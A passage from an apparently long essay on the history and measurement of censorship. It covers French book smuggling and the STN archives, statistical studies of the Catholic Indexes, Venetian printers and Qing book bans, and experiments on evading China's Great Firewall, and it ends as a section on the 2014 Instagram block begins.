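Take a harmless pirated book of 20 sheets, which makes 320 pages in the common octavo format. The STN normally charged one sou a sheet, so the book cost 20 sous, or one livre. If 500 sheets of paper weighed about 20 pounds, a quintal held 125 copies. The three charges add up to 29 livres, or between four and five sous a copy, which raises the price by a little under a quarter. If inspectors also seized one bale in ten, the other nine would have to cover the loss, and each copy that arrived would have cost about 27 sous. (The weight of the paper and the rate of seizure are assumptions. The sum also leaves out bribes, and ordinary cart freight, which legal books paid too.)

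Smuggling could still be profitable at that price. A memorandum to the French government complained that French publishers often could not make a profit at two or three sous a sheet, which would be 40 to 60 sous for the same book. Darnton suspects that Charles-Joseph Panckoucke wrote it. He was the most powerful publisher in Paris, wanted protection from the Swiss, and had reason to exaggerate. But part of the gap was real, and the government had widened it with a tax on paper in 1771, which helped push the price of a good ream to 11 livres in Paris, compared with 8 in Switzerland. Banned books had no legal edition to undercut, so sellers could charge more for them.

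The people who handled the books took the greatest risks. A. J. Revol, a dealer in Lyon, told the STN that he had risked his liberty, life, health, money and reputation, and had used weapons to force customs men to return seized bales. He was defending his bill at the time and may have exaggerated. Madame La Noue, a widow who stored books at Versailles, wrote in January 1783 that officers had followed a driver to her door, seized six crates and questioned her for two weeks about who owned them. She refused to say. The Paris bookseller Desauges and his son both spent time in the Bastille, and Darnton now thinks Desauges probably became a police spy who helped arrange seizures of the STN's books.

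### Orders or sales

Darnton used the STN's papers to find out which forbidden books the French wanted. He counted orders from a sample of booksellers for 28,212 copies of 457 clandestine works, according to FBTEE's *Project design notes* (2012). Voltaire came first, followed closely by the atheist Baron d'Holbach and Mathieu Pidansat de Mairobert, who wrote a scandalous life of Louis XV's mistress. Darnton argued that such books had destroyed the monarchy's sacred aura before the Revolution. If he was right, French censorship had failed at its most important task.

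Burrows and Mark Curran built the French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe (FBTEE) database from the STN's account books. It records what the firm actually sent out, about 413,000 sales to 2,895 clients. Burrows and Curran concluded that the orders Darnton used were a poor guide to the illegal trade.

One problem is that a bookseller could order a book that did not exist. In 1971 Darnton cited an order from June 1784 by Bruzard de Mauvelain, a dealer in Troyes, as a sign that the STN was selling more scandalous pamphlets than before. Mauvelain wanted six copies of *Le passe-temps d'Antoinette*, about the queen. Burrows found that nobody ever wrote it. According to Seaward, the title came from the marquis de Pelleport, a French writer in London who had threatened to publish such a work in 1783 as blackmail while bargaining with the French police.

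The STN also stocked a narrower range of books than it advertised. Curran (2013) calculates in *Beyond the Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* that more than 90 per cent of what it sold came from its own presses or from elsewhere in French-speaking Switzerland. *Le Gazetier cuirassé*, a notorious attack on the French court, came out in 1771, but the STN did not handle a copy until 1790. A paper at the American Historical Association's meeting (2012) reported that many of the banned books in Darnton's survey were not available through the firm.

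Darnton answered in his *Review of The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe, 1769-1794* (2012), praising the database but arguing that sales figures mislead in other ways. The best-selling work in it, with 16,787 copies, was a 72-page pamphlet about a court case in Geneva that one of the parties had paid the STN to print. Few people outside Switzerland can have heard of it. Many of the STN's customers were wholesalers. Pierre Gosse of The Hague, for example, sold most of his books in France and England, but the database maps them all to The Hague.

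Darnton had chosen orders because booksellers could ask for anything, whereas the STN could sell only what it could get. He had used only regular customers to keep the numbers reliable, and had checked the results against police raids, customs seizures and other catalogues of forbidden books. He accepted that the STN often failed to fill orders and that he should not have implied its network extended far beyond Switzerland.

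Each side is right about a different question. Orders are better evidence of what readers wanted, though even regular customers mostly chose from the STN's lists. Deliveries matter more for judging whether censorship kept books out of France, and an order the firm never filled may even be a small success for the censor. Neither set of figures covers the Dutch and German suppliers, who may have sold what the STN could not.

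Burrows has since turned to other evidence, including the records of an amnesty for pirated books that the French government held between 1777 and 1780. Inspectors stamped booksellers' stock, which made it legal. The surviving records cover forty towns and more than 416,000 books. At Besançon, a town of 32,000 people, the inspectors found 18,730 copies of a single Catholic prayer manual. Burrows estimates from these and other records that well over three quarters of illegal books were piracies of permitted works. Books that the government objected to for their content came to just under three million copies over twenty years. In *The Most Popular Authors of Enlightenment France* (2023), he puts them at no more than five per cent of all books entering circulation.

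These estimates are extrapolated from partial records, and many people could read a single copy of a banned book. But they change the meaning of the smuggling stories, because most of the books that got past the inspectors broke a Paris publisher's monopoly, and the government had much less reason to fear them than the guild did.

### The order of June 1783

The French government feared libels, which were scandalous works about the court and the royal family, and French writers in London had learned to demand money for not publishing them. In 1774 the government cleared the debts of Charles Théveneau de Morande and granted him 4,000 livres a year in return for destroying his biography of Madame du Barry, the king's mistress. He had 3,000 copies burned in a London kiln, and apparently none survived. Such complete destruction was rare, and it was possible because the author still had the whole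 edition. The payment also encouraged imitators. In the spring of 1783 a police inspector went to London to buy off Pelleport and a publisher, but they rejected his offer.

The foreign minister, the comte de Vergennes, then tried to stop the smuggling at the border. On 12 June 1783 he ordered the General Farm to send every imported book to the Paris guild for inspection before delivery. A crate going from Geneva to Lyon now had to go to Paris first. The order also transferred the power to sign customs permits from provincial dealers, some of whom were the smugglers' partners, to their competitors in Paris.

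Protests came from Lille within two weeks. Booksellers in Lyon said they had stopped all their imports, normally 2,000 quintals a year, or about 250,000 copies of the 20-sheet book. By January 1784, the STN had almost stopped shipping to Geneva, from where other dealers had sent many of its books on to France. Seaward reports that in 1785 and 1786 the firm sent only 2,500 books to western France and almost nothing to the other provinces. The firm explained in a 1785 letter that it knew of no legal route except through Paris and did not want to risk confiscation and fines.

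The inspection was probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of the detour. A Paris publisher had every reason to stop a pirated copy of his own book and no reason to hurry anyone else's through. A bookseller in Rouen calculated that the detour would add 61 livres 15 sous to the cost of a 600-pound crate, or just over 10 livres a quintal, which is much less than the smugglers' charges in the table. The detour would have cost more from Lyon, but Darnton's remark that it would cost more than the books were worth seems too strong.

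Curran has pointed out an apparent contradiction in Darnton's work: smugglers could cross mountain passes, yet the government could ruin the trade by changing the rules. Both can be true if the passes were mainly a supplement to the roads. Men with packs could carry some books over the Jura, but a large business needed wagons on good roads, and the wagons needed valid papers. The letters from Michaut and Faivre about mountain carriers date from after the order. The control point worked because books were heavy. Model weights can cross a border without physical transport, so the closer parallel in AI is the trade in chips, where smugglers have also found ways round the controls.

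The order also had gaps. Officials often granted exemptions, and one dealer in Liège sent several crates through France before customs stopped one in June 1784. Jean-André Périsse-Duluc, a bookseller in Lyon, listed eleven ways to get around the order, but he was trying to persuade the government to withdraw it, so he wanted it to look useless. In November 1785 the government exempted books that were only passing through France to another country, but books for French readers still had to go to Paris.

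The STN had other troubles too. It suspended payments in 1784 and had a deficit of 75,000 livres by August 1785, partly because customers did not pay their bills. Andrew Pettegree, in History Today's *The Business of Books*, blames the crash of 1783 on unsold stock, after rival pirates had flooded the market with editions of Voltaire and Rousseau. According to Burrows, the STN's clandestine trade with France had already dried up after 1778, following new book-trade rules in 1777. The 1783 order can therefore have ended only what was left of that trade, although the firm's total sales had peaked as recently as 1781 and 1782.

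A glut of books would also have hurt many firms at once, so the decline of publishers in Lausanne and Bouillon in the same years doesn't show that the order was responsible. The speed of the change is better evidence that it was, because unsold stock builds up slowly and would not have made the booksellers of Lille protest in June 1783. The two causes probably made each other worse, since a publisher with a full warehouse was least able to withstand losing his largest foreign market.

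Vergennes had accepted heavy damage to legal trade as well. Booksellers often paid for imports with their own books, so both imports and exports suffered. His officials replied that the security of the state mattered more than commerce. But Louis-Sébastien Mercier, one of the STN's best-selling authors, wrote to the firm that libels were a pretext for making money. Seaward thinks protecting Paris publishers was a secondary motive, because Vergennes kept the order in place after learning how badly it hurt the provinces.

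It could do little about pamphlets that originated in Paris. Jean-Charles-Pierre Lenoir, the head of the Paris police, complained that courtiers had libels printed or protected their printers. His men could arrest only the hawkers, who often did not know where the pamphlets came from.

Even so, libels against Marie-Antoinette seem to have been scarce before the Revolution. After 1789 the revolutionaries found a large collection of scandalous works about her and the court that the police had locked up in the Bastille. Burrows found none about her in the STN's accounts before 1790. The first in the customs registers of confiscated books is a consignment that inspectors seized on 7 July 1789, a week before the Bastille fell. Inspectors could have missed earlier ones, but if such libels had been arriving in large numbers for years, it is hard to see why neither the inspectors nor the STN's bookkeepers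 recorded any. FBTEE's *The Illegal Book Trade Revisited* describes a plan to use the full customs registers to test which controls had the most effect.

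## Statistical studies of banned authors, printers and subjects

The STN's accounts record what one firm sold to France, but nobody can tell from them what it would have sold if the government had banned nothing. Economists have tried to answer this sort of question with library catalogues, which list hundreds of thousands of early books by author, printer, place and year.

Counting books before and after a ban does not show how much of the change the ban caused. If Paris printers issued fewer works by a heretic after the city's theologians put him on their Index in 1544, the ban may have been the reason, but readers may also have tired of him, or a war may have slowed all printing. Difference-in-differences addresses this by adding a comparison group of similar authors who were not banned. If printers cut the banned author from 50 editions to 20 and the similar authors from 50 to 40, the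 researcher attributes ten of the lost editions to other causes and twenty to the ban.

Comparing banned authors with permitted ones works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the ban, so researchers check whether they did before it. The comparison is also misleading if the ban affects the permitted authors. Printers may turn to permitted authors instead, whose gains then make the ban look more destructive than it was. Or, out of fear, they may drop permitted authors who resemble the banned ones, so both groups shrink and the comparison understates the damage.

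### Banned authors in Catholic Europe

In *Freedom of the Press?*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) searched a catalogue of about 710,000 European editions for the 2,118 authors on the Catholic Indexes of the sixteenth century. They treated each Index separately. For the Paris Index of 1544, they recorded whether anyone in each city within 500 kilometres of Paris had printed a given author in a given decade. They did this for both listed and unlisted authors, over about three decades on either side of the ban.

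Before the Index, a listed author had a 2.3% chance of appearing in print in a given city and decade. The chance was low because most authors never had an edition in most cities. After 1544 it fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to unlisted authors, a drop of about two thirds. The two groups had followed similar trends in the decades before, which makes it more likely that the ban caused the drop.

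The size of the fall depends on which authors count as banned. The main estimate uses only those on the first Paris list. When Becker and colleagues added authors from later Paris lists, the fall shrank to 0.008, about a third of the main estimate. Some shrinkage is expected, because an author who joined the list in 1556 was still legal for the first twelve years.

They also matched authors rather than titles, because catalogues record the same title in too many different ways. Every book by a listed author therefore counts as forbidden. This is correct for the about 65% of listed authors whose entire output the Church had condemned. For the rest, the figures mix banned books with legal ones, which probably makes the bans look weaker than they were. The figures also measure printing rather than reading, which may have fallen much less because Parisians could still borrow old copies or buy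 smuggled ones.

The falls were mostly larger inside the state that issued the Index. In this table, brackets mark estimates that chance could easily explain.

| Index | Chance of printing before | Change, all cities within 500 km | Change inside the issuing state | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 0.023 | −0.015 | −0.021 | −0.013 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 0.026 | −0.013 | −0.025 | −0.010 |
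| Venice, 1549 | 0.019 | −0.014 | −0.030 | −0.012 |
| Rome, 1559 | 0.005 | −0.005 | −0.004 | (−0.005) |
| Antwerp, 1569 | 0.017 | (−0.004) | (−0.005) | (−0.003) |
| Parma, 1580 | 0.011 | −0.006 | −0.007 | −0.005 |
| Munich, 1582 | 0.013 | (−0.003) | −0.012 | (−0.002) |

Munich is the clearest case. The printing of listed authors fell sharply inside Bavaria, but Munich's Index made no measurable difference across the whole circle, which includes many cities outside Bavaria. There is no clear gap of this kind for Rome, probably because other Italian governments, including Venice, also enforced the Roman list.

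The table probably exaggerates the importance of borders slightly. A large printing centre already issued more books by listed authors, so the same proportional fall produces a bigger number there. Becker and colleagues estimate smaller falls outside France, the Low Countries and Venice, but these are still too large to put down to chance. Their estimates therefore don't quite support their conclusion that Indexes worked only in the state that issued them. Lists published in neighbouring places may explain some of these falls. The theologians of Louvain published their list two years after Paris and condemned many of the same people.

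The Venetian row needs particular care because nobody enforced the 1549 list. Even the shortest period that Becker and colleagues tried runs past 1559, when Venice started enforcing an Index, so that later Index may have caused much of the fall they date from 1549.

Piety, as well as enforcement, may have led printers to obey. Becker and colleagues estimated local piety by counting nearby towns named after saints. In cities with many such towns nearby, the Paris Index cut the chance of printing by 0.020, compared with 0.009 elsewhere, and the Louvain and Venice indexes showed a similar pattern. Place names are a crude measure of a printer's beliefs, but the result is consistent with the Church's reliance on confession, which worked only on people who took it seriously.

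### Where the method finds nothing

In Spain, the Index of 1551 seems to have had almost no effect. The chance of printing a listed author was only 0.002 beforehand. The estimated fall is also about 0.002, but it disappears when the count includes authors from later Spanish lists, and Becker and colleagues treat it as no effect. They don't conclude that Spanish censorship was weak. The Inquisition had been at work there since 1478, long before it printed a list, and Spanish presses had hardly ever issued the ten leading Protestant authors. Difference-in-differences measures only changes, so a new ban appears to have no effect where the authorities had already scared printers away.

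Becker and colleagues found that the early lists from Paris and Venice reduced the printing of Protestant reformers, but the lists from 1559 onwards had no measurable effect on it. The Roman and Parma Indexes did reduce the printing of other authors. Becker and colleagues suggest that by then the Protestant movement was too well established for the Church to contain, while dissent among Catholics could still be contained.

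That explanation fits Antwerp and Munich, where the chance of printing a listed reformer was around 0.02 before the ban and stayed there. The circles around them included many cities whose rulers had no intention of obeying. It doesn't fit the circle around Rome, where the chance was already 0.001, so the Index of 1559 had almost nothing left to reduce, much as in Spain. The comparison group is also a problem here, because the censors had not listed the reformers in it. If Catholic printers avoided all Protestants, listed or not, the two groups would look the same however well the ban worked.

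### Printing that moved

Printers elsewhere may have taken over books that Paris stopped printing, so a fall in Paris does not show that a book had fewer printings overall. For banned authors, the estimates give little support to the claim, made in an older history of the Index, that the Paris lists drove business to Lyon and other provincial towns, where the theologians had less control. These authors' chance of appearing in print fell by 0.023 within 250 kilometres of Paris and by 0.013 in the cities further out, where it should have risen if printers there had picked up the lost trade.

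Printing may still have moved further away. Becker and colleagues traced 6,853 editions of Luther and found that after the Roman Index of 1564 the average place of printing was 75 kilometres further north and 11 kilometres further east. They take this as a sign that printing shifted to Protestant territory. But the average would also move north if southern printers stopped and northern printers produced no more than before.

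The shares within the German lands suggest a mixture of displacement and real decline. Listed authors' share of all editions peaked around 1550 in Catholic cities and then dropped steeply, while in Protestant cities it had been about 60% for decades and declined more gently. Becker and colleagues do not estimate total output for Europe, which would be needed to separate displacement from decline. The distinction would have mattered little to a pope who mainly wanted Catholics to be orthodox, whether Luther's printers had closed or moved to Saxony.

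People may have moved as well as presses. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert report in *The unintended consequences of censorship* (2022), a summary for general readers, that German cities which defied the Index attracted more famous people and grew faster. The link with famous people is weak. In their main estimate, a city gained about one extra famous newcomer for every 800 extra forbidden editions, and scholars may have brought the forbidden books with them. The 2021 paper describes the growth result as faster growth in cities where the share of forbidden books rose, but its printed formula subtracts the later share from the earlier one. Unless the formula is a misprint, the result would mean that cities grew faster where the share fell.

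### Venetian firms and their rivals

Comino and colleagues looked at the people who had to decide what to print. They followed 27 family firms that were in business in Venice both before 1540 and after 1575. For each firm they worked out how many of its books from before 1547, when Venice set up its heresy court, later appeared on an Index. This divided the firms into 18 with more exposure to the censors and nine with little or none. (The figures here come from their 2021 paper; a journal published a later version in 2024.)

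Before 1559, the two groups' output moved together, and an exposed firm published on average 3.3 more editions a year than a less exposed one. Afterwards the less exposed firms averaged 9.8. If the old gap had held, the exposed firms would have averaged 13.1, but they published 6.7 fewer, a relative fall of 51%. The gap kept widening and was close to ten editions a year by 1585.

A relative fall of half doesn't mean that the exposed firms lost half their business to the Inquisition, because their rivals gained from it. To separate the two, Comino and colleagues compared the Venetians with 20 German and Swiss firms that the Roman Index barely reached. Measured against these, exposed firms lost about three editions a year and less exposed firms gained about three. But there were twice as many exposed firms. Eighteen firms losing three editions each makes 54, and nine firms gaining three each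 makes 27, so only about half of the lost output reappeared elsewhere in the group. The 27 firms published roughly 190 editions a year between them, which puts the net loss at around one in seven. (This is a rough sum, and it leaves out new firms. More of those opened after 1559, though most of the extra ones closed within three years.)

The leading firms also changed. In the decade before the Inquisition became active, the three largest firms in the sample were Bindoni, Scoto and Nicolini, which were all exposed. By 1578–87 the largest were Giunta, Gardane and Rampazetto, and none of these was exposed. Exposed firms also went out of business about 38 years earlier on average. Some Venetian printers therefore had a commercial reason to welcome censorship, although nobody had granted them a monopoly as the Crown had in London.

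Titles that later appeared on an Index made up only about 3% of what the exposed firms printed before 1547, so banned books cannot directly account for losses of this size. The rest of the decline must have come from a chilling effect on books that nobody had banned.

The firms seem to have withdrawn mainly from Italian literature. Venetian printers issued about ten new editions a year in each category of literature before 1559 and about five afterwards, while output in other subjects stayed level. The decline was in poetry, plays and stories in Italian, and literature in Latin hardly declined. Religious publishing did not fall significantly either, perhaps because orthodox prayer books replaced suspect theology. Printers had most reason to be unsure about literature because the rule on obscenity was vague.

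Exposed firms also became less willing to publish sixteenth-century writers, even ones who never appeared on any Index, and writers whom nobody in Venice had published before. A printer could be fairly confident that inquisitors would approve an ancient poet they had been passing for years, but it was harder to predict what they would decide about a new writer. This probably hurt beginning writers most.

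If the Inquisition caused the decline, firms that had published more banned books should have declined more, but Comino and colleagues found no such pattern. Firms with moderate exposure fell as much as those with the most, and when they tested the exact share of banned books, they found no significant effect. They reply that an arrest or an excommunication hurt a printer just as much whether he had one banned title or ten. That is plausible, but with only nine firms in the comparison group, some other difference between the two groups, such as a change in taste that hurt publishers of Italian stories, could also explain part of the result. The study also counts editions rather than copies, so a firm that printed fewer titles in larger runs would seem to have shrunk more than it did.

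### A model of what Italian scholars lost

Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, studied how such choices affected scholarship over two centuries. They collected data on nearly 3,000 published members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and counted each one's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions. In 1470–1539 the median Italian scholar had 93 publications, compared with 53 for Europe as a whole. By 1680–1749 the Italian median had fallen to 27, while the European median was 51.

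The Church mostly condemned the most successful people. The median censored author had about twelve times as many publications as the median scholar among scholars of 1540–1609, and about six times as many among those of 1680–1749. Blasutto and de la Croix think the gap narrowed because talented people had moved into safer fields, and mention Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician who gave up mathematics for church law. They accept that the Church may also have changed its targets.

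They estimated the total loss with a model in which a generation lasts 70 years. Each scholar reads the available books and keeps the best ideas from the conformist books and from the non-conformist ones. He adds something new to each set, which gives two possible books, and a printer publishes whichever is worth more. The Church then removes a fixed fraction of the non-conformist books before the next generation can read them.

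The damage accumulates. Scholars who have read fewer non-conformist books write worse ones, so printers choose fewer of them, and the next generation has fewer still. The arithmetic is simple if one uses odds, meaning the non-conformist share divided by the conformist share. The last generation's odds affect both how good the non-conformist books are and how many there are to read, so they enter the equation twice. With 18% of non-conformist books removed, 82% remain, and

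new odds = 0.82 × old odds × old odds.

A starting share of 51.5%, which rounds to the 52% that Blasutto and de la Croix estimate for 1470–1539, gives odds of 51.5 divided by 48.5, or 1.06. Squaring the odds and multiplying by 0.82 gives about 0.92, or a share of 48%. Repeating this for two more generations lowers the share to 41% and then 29%. Without censorship, the 0.82 drops out and the share rises to 53%, 56% and then 62%.

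A modest rate of censorship can therefore have a large effect, but only because Italy started close to a tipping point. In this model, non-conformist work grows if its share is above 50% and dies out if it is below. Removing 18% of the books raises that threshold to about 55%. Non-conformist scholarship would have withered without any Index if Italy had started at 49%, and would have kept growing despite the Index if it had started at 56%. Nobody has observed the starting share. The catalogues show only that 5% to 11% of scholars in each period had a censored work. The 18%, 52% and 29% figures are values that make the model fit those shares and the publication counts.

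The main estimate is that without censorship, scholars' average log publications in 1680–1749 would have been 43% higher, at 6.0 instead of 4.2. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means about six times as many publications for a typical scholar. Alternative versions of the model give increases in the log average of between 27% and 59%. By comparison, the log average would have been 12% higher if Italian incomes had not fallen by a fifth over the period.

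About half of the loss comes from the move to safer work, and the other half from the declining quality of the books in each field. The split is approximate because the two overlap. Once non-conformist books have become worse, abandoning them adds less to the loss. In the main version of the model, printers move to safer books because the dangerous ones on offer are no longer as good. Nobody avoids a dangerous subject out of fear of the Inquisition, so the first half of the loss doesn't measure the effect of fear. Blasutto and de la Croix added fear in a separate check.

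They also tested the model on Great Britain, and with censorship set to zero it reproduced the British rise in publications fairly well. This supports the model less than it seems to, because England required books to be licensed before printing for most of the period up to 1695. The model is useful for showing how a small loss of books could compound over generations, but the 43% figure deserves much less confidence.

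### Unbanned books in Qing China

The best measurements of a chilling effect come from China. *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship* (Bai, Jia and Yang, 2024) uses a catalogue of 161,007 titles from 1662 to 1949, which Chinese bibliographers had sorted into about 50 standard subjects. While the Qianlong emperor's scholars were compiling his collection of books between 1772 and 1783, they approved about 10,000 works and banned 3,102. The bans fell heavily on chronicles, imperial decrees, military strategy and some religions, where a book might question the dynasty's right to rule. The scholars mostly left medical works and family registers alone.

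Bai and colleagues could therefore compare subjects by how heavily the censors had banned them. On average, the censors had banned 12% of a subject's collected titles, with a standard deviation (the typical spread) of 16 percentage points. From 1773 to 1839, a subject with a ban rate one standard deviation higher, say 28% instead of 12%, produced about 18% fewer titles. A different statistical model gives 15%. In the eleven decades before the campaign, there was no such difference between subjects later banned heavily and those later banned lightly.

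The emperor's officials had not condemned most of the missing books. Bai and colleagues broke every title into keywords and found that words from banned titles made up only 2.3% of the total. Titles without those words also declined, as did the roughly 85% of books whose titles were least like the banned ones. Fewer new words appeared in the heavily banned subjects, a sign that authors or publishers were avoiding new topics as well as old controversies.

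How officials ran the campaign helps explain why caution spread so far. Local officials collected the books, and the number they confiscated could affect their promotion, so they often searched for more than the list required. Neighbours with a grudge could report each other. Most owners of a banned book only lost the book. But there were about a hundred prosecutions for offensive writing in Qianlong's reign, and the worst ended with the execution of the author, the publisher and members of their families. Publishers could not know in advance which of these outcomes they would face.

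Frightening publishers was probably the only practical way for the Qing state to police printing, and it worked even though the trade had no obvious control point. Publishers used carved wooden blocks, which needed little capital, and they were scattered across the empire. The state therefore had no small group to inspect like London's 20 master printers.

Most records don't show whether an author or a publisher held back out of fear, because the book is missing either way. Bai and colleagues separated the two for some of the 5,805 authors whose dates they knew. Authors who had died before 1773 could not censor themselves, yet publishers issued fewer of their works in heavily banned subjects between 1773 and 1839, so the publishers must have been holding back. To detect self-censorship by authors, the researchers looked at books that came out after 1840, when publishers were no longer holding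 back. Authors who had lived through the years of suppression were still under-represented in the heavily banned subjects, while those who had died before 1773 were not. The survivors had apparently written less on these subjects in the first place. Bai and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

Bans seem to have reduced the number of titles mainly by reducing the number of publishers. In a subject one standard deviation more heavily banned, the number of publishers fell by 22%, and when Bai and colleagues controlled for this, the fall in titles disappeared. Few firms lasted long enough to change their policy, but old ones closed and new ones chose other subjects.

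The catalogue lists only books with a surviving copy, so the decline in dangerous subjects could reflect books that were printed as before but later lost. However, the officials of the 1770s and 1780s confiscated books that already existed, which should have removed more of the older titles in heavily banned subjects than the later ones and made the decline look smaller than it was. Some of the decline may also have come from readers who stopped buying dangerous books. Bai and colleagues say that they cannot fully separate demand from supply.

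### Recovery after seventy years

In the 1840s the heavily banned subjects began to recover, although no emperor had relaxed the rules, and they soon returned to the same trend as the others. Britain had weakened the government by defeating China in the Opium War of 1839–42 and forcing it to open certain ports to foreigners. From 1851 a civil war, the Taiping Rebellion, weakened it further.

Regional differences support the idea that weaker state control caused the recovery. Between 1773 and 1839, the chance that anyone in a prefecture published in a heavily banned subject fell by about 13%, both in the future treaty ports and elsewhere. After 1840 the treaty ports recovered strongly, while the decline continued in other prefectures until the dynasty fell in 1911. State publishers also did not return to these subjects until 1911. The ports were richer and more open to foreign ideas, so readers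 there might have wanted such books more anyway. But state and private publishers served much the same educated public, so demand alone is unlikely to explain why state publishers waited seventy years longer.

Suppression had lasted about three generations without permanently reducing the number of titles. This is hard to reconcile with the Italian model, in which each generation learns from fewer books and the damage grows. One difference is that more than half of the banned Chinese books survived, so readers in the 1840s had books to start from. Another is that the Chinese decline came mostly from caution, and people can stop being cautious much faster than they can rebuild a lost field of study.

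The recovery, however, only returned publishing to its trend, and there is no clear sign that publishers later made up for the titles lost to seventy years of caution. The variety of words from banned titles stayed below its old level until 1911, even as related subjects recovered. Of the 3,102 books that the emperor's officials banned, 1,319 have no surviving copy.

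## Field experiments and sudden blocks on the Chinese internet

The censors of Venice, Paris and Qing China dealt with objects that somebody had to print, store and carry. On the internet, China has kept most foreign news from most of its people for more than twenty years, even though a student can get past its barrier in a minute. In 2000 President Bill Clinton compared censoring the internet to "trying to nail jello to a wall," and many others expected censorship to become impossible because a web page costs almost nothing to copy and crosses a border in a fraction of a second.

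Since 2003, the Great Firewall has stopped computers in mainland China from connecting to foreign websites that the government objects to. Anyone can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through a computer abroad. In the mid-2010s, VPNs were free or cost up to $25 a month, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated them, but only a few per cent of internet users regularly used one. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested what would happen if VPNs were free.

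### Free access for Beijing students

In November 2015 Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, most of them at one of the most elite and liberal in the country. They set aside 331 who already used a bypass tool and assigned the other 1,476 at random to four groups. (The detailed figures here come from Chen and Yang's 2018 version of the paper.)

| Group | Students | Free VPN for 18 months | Encouragement to read foreign news |
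|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

The VPN was one of the best on the market. The students knew that it logged, under an anonymous number, the foreign sites each of them visited. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters about blocked websites and how those sites' reporting differed from the domestic press. For the last two, they received four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer they could find within a couple of minutes on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

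Only 55% of the access-only group ever switched the VPN on. Ignored messages do not explain this, since 86% of the students who won a video subscription in the same mailing activated it within a week. Active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, led by Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news, and that share did not grow over time.

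The newsletters made no difference either, but the quizzes got encouraged students who had activated the VPN to go from reading almost none of the *New York Times* to reading it for 5.6 minutes a week. The payments stopped in March 2016, but the students were still reading when the experiment ended thirteen months later. They read more in weeks with a lot of censored news, and more than doubled their usual time when the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, came out. At the end, 23% of the group paid to keep the VPN.

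Paying American subscribers average only about thirteen minutes a week, and five or six was enough to change the students' opinions. Compared with students who had not read foreign news, the encouraged group reported about a fifth less trust in the central government and expected economic growth of 5.9% in 2017 instead of 6.8%. They were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to say they had joined a protest. Some of their new beliefs were wrong. For example, they expected the Shanghai stock market to fall during 2017, but it rose.

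### Why so few students looked

Price and setup time cannot explain the access-only group's lack of interest, because the VPN was free and took less than a minute to set up. Fear is a more serious possibility, but Chen and Yang argue against it because $2.50 would hardly persuade a frightened person to read a banned newspaper. Ignorance of censorship doesn't explain it either, since fewer than 1% of the students said they had not known about it.

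Chen and Yang think the students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. A student who expects little from a blocked newspaper doesn't open it, and so never finds out that the expectation was wrong. The quizzes changed this by paying students to look. Afterwards, these students rated foreign news as more informative, while students who had received the encouragement without a VPN did not change their minds. Habit could also explain why the quizzed students kept reading, and the experiment was not designed to rule that out.

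Italian doctors in 1559, by contrast, were losing books they already used. Most of the Beijing students had grown up behind the firewall and had experienced no such loss. A ban that has lasted long enough to shape people's expectations probably needs less enforcement than a new one.

Word of mouth did little to make up for the lack of interest. If a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. One obstacle is that people cannot ask about an event they have never heard of. Chen and Yang used these figures to simulate giving every student a free VPN. The share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers would rise by only three points. With the encouragement as well, it would rise by another thirty points, to 98%. So the same firewall could be very effective or nearly useless, depending on how many people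 wanted to get past it. The simulation assumes that the government would not respond, which is unlikely.

About a quarter of the students dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in each group. Chen and Yang also warn against generalizing from elite students, who may be more curious than other Chinese people but have more to gain from the existing system.

### Fear, friction and flooding

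*Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts 2014) divides online censorship into three methods. Fear is the threat of punishment. Friction makes information harder to reach by requiring a little more time, money or effort. Flooding surrounds unwelcome information with so much other material that people are less likely to come across it.

In *China is weaponizing online distraction* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), Roberts explains that the Chinese government continues to use fear against journalists and activists, but cannot credibly threaten everyone with an internet connection. Threats against a small group can still cause a chilling effect, as they did among Venetian printers and Qing publishers.

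Google is Roberts's main example of friction. In 2010 the company stopped censoring its Chinese search results, and the government began to slow down its services. Only about a quarter of requests to Gmail got through. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% by 2013. The slowness cannot explain all of this decline, because the government also blocked Google's uncensored Hong Kong search page, and some observers thought the Chinese search engine Baidu was already winning. But when Roberts interviewed young people in China in the summer of 2010, most of those who had used Gmail had already switched to a Chinese service. Many did not know that the government was behind the delays, but a few did and kept using Google as a protest.

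Censors remove fewer posts at weekends, which allows a better test of friction. Roberts compared online discussion of 120 self-immolations from 2011 to 2013, most of them protests by Tibetans. Discussion lasted longer when the event fell on a weekend. People also have more free time then, which may explain some of the difference.

Friction stops working when one organization can get around it for everyone else. The US embassy in Beijing published hourly readings of the city's air pollution on Twitter, which the firewall blocked. The official Chinese figures were consistently lower. Around the start of 2012, the Chinese environmental group Green Beagle began copying the embassy's readings to an unblocked website. Within about a month, the government received more than 1,500 petitions for better data, and Beijing promised to publish some. Safeguards on open-weight AI models have the same weakness,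 since one person can remove them for everyone else.

For flooding, Roberts points to Communist Party slogans such as "harmonious society", which newspapers across the country print in unison. She found about 71,000 mentions of that phrase on one Chinese website's blogs. This is good evidence that people repeat what they see everywhere, but weaker evidence that the slogans keep them from finding anything else.

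### The Instagram block of 2014

Chinese users could reach Instagram freely until 29 September 2014, when the government blocked it three days into large protests in Hong Kong. Officials were apparently worried about pictures of police using tear gas. Roberts and another political scientist, William Hobbs, used the block to study what people do when they suddenly lose something they use every day.

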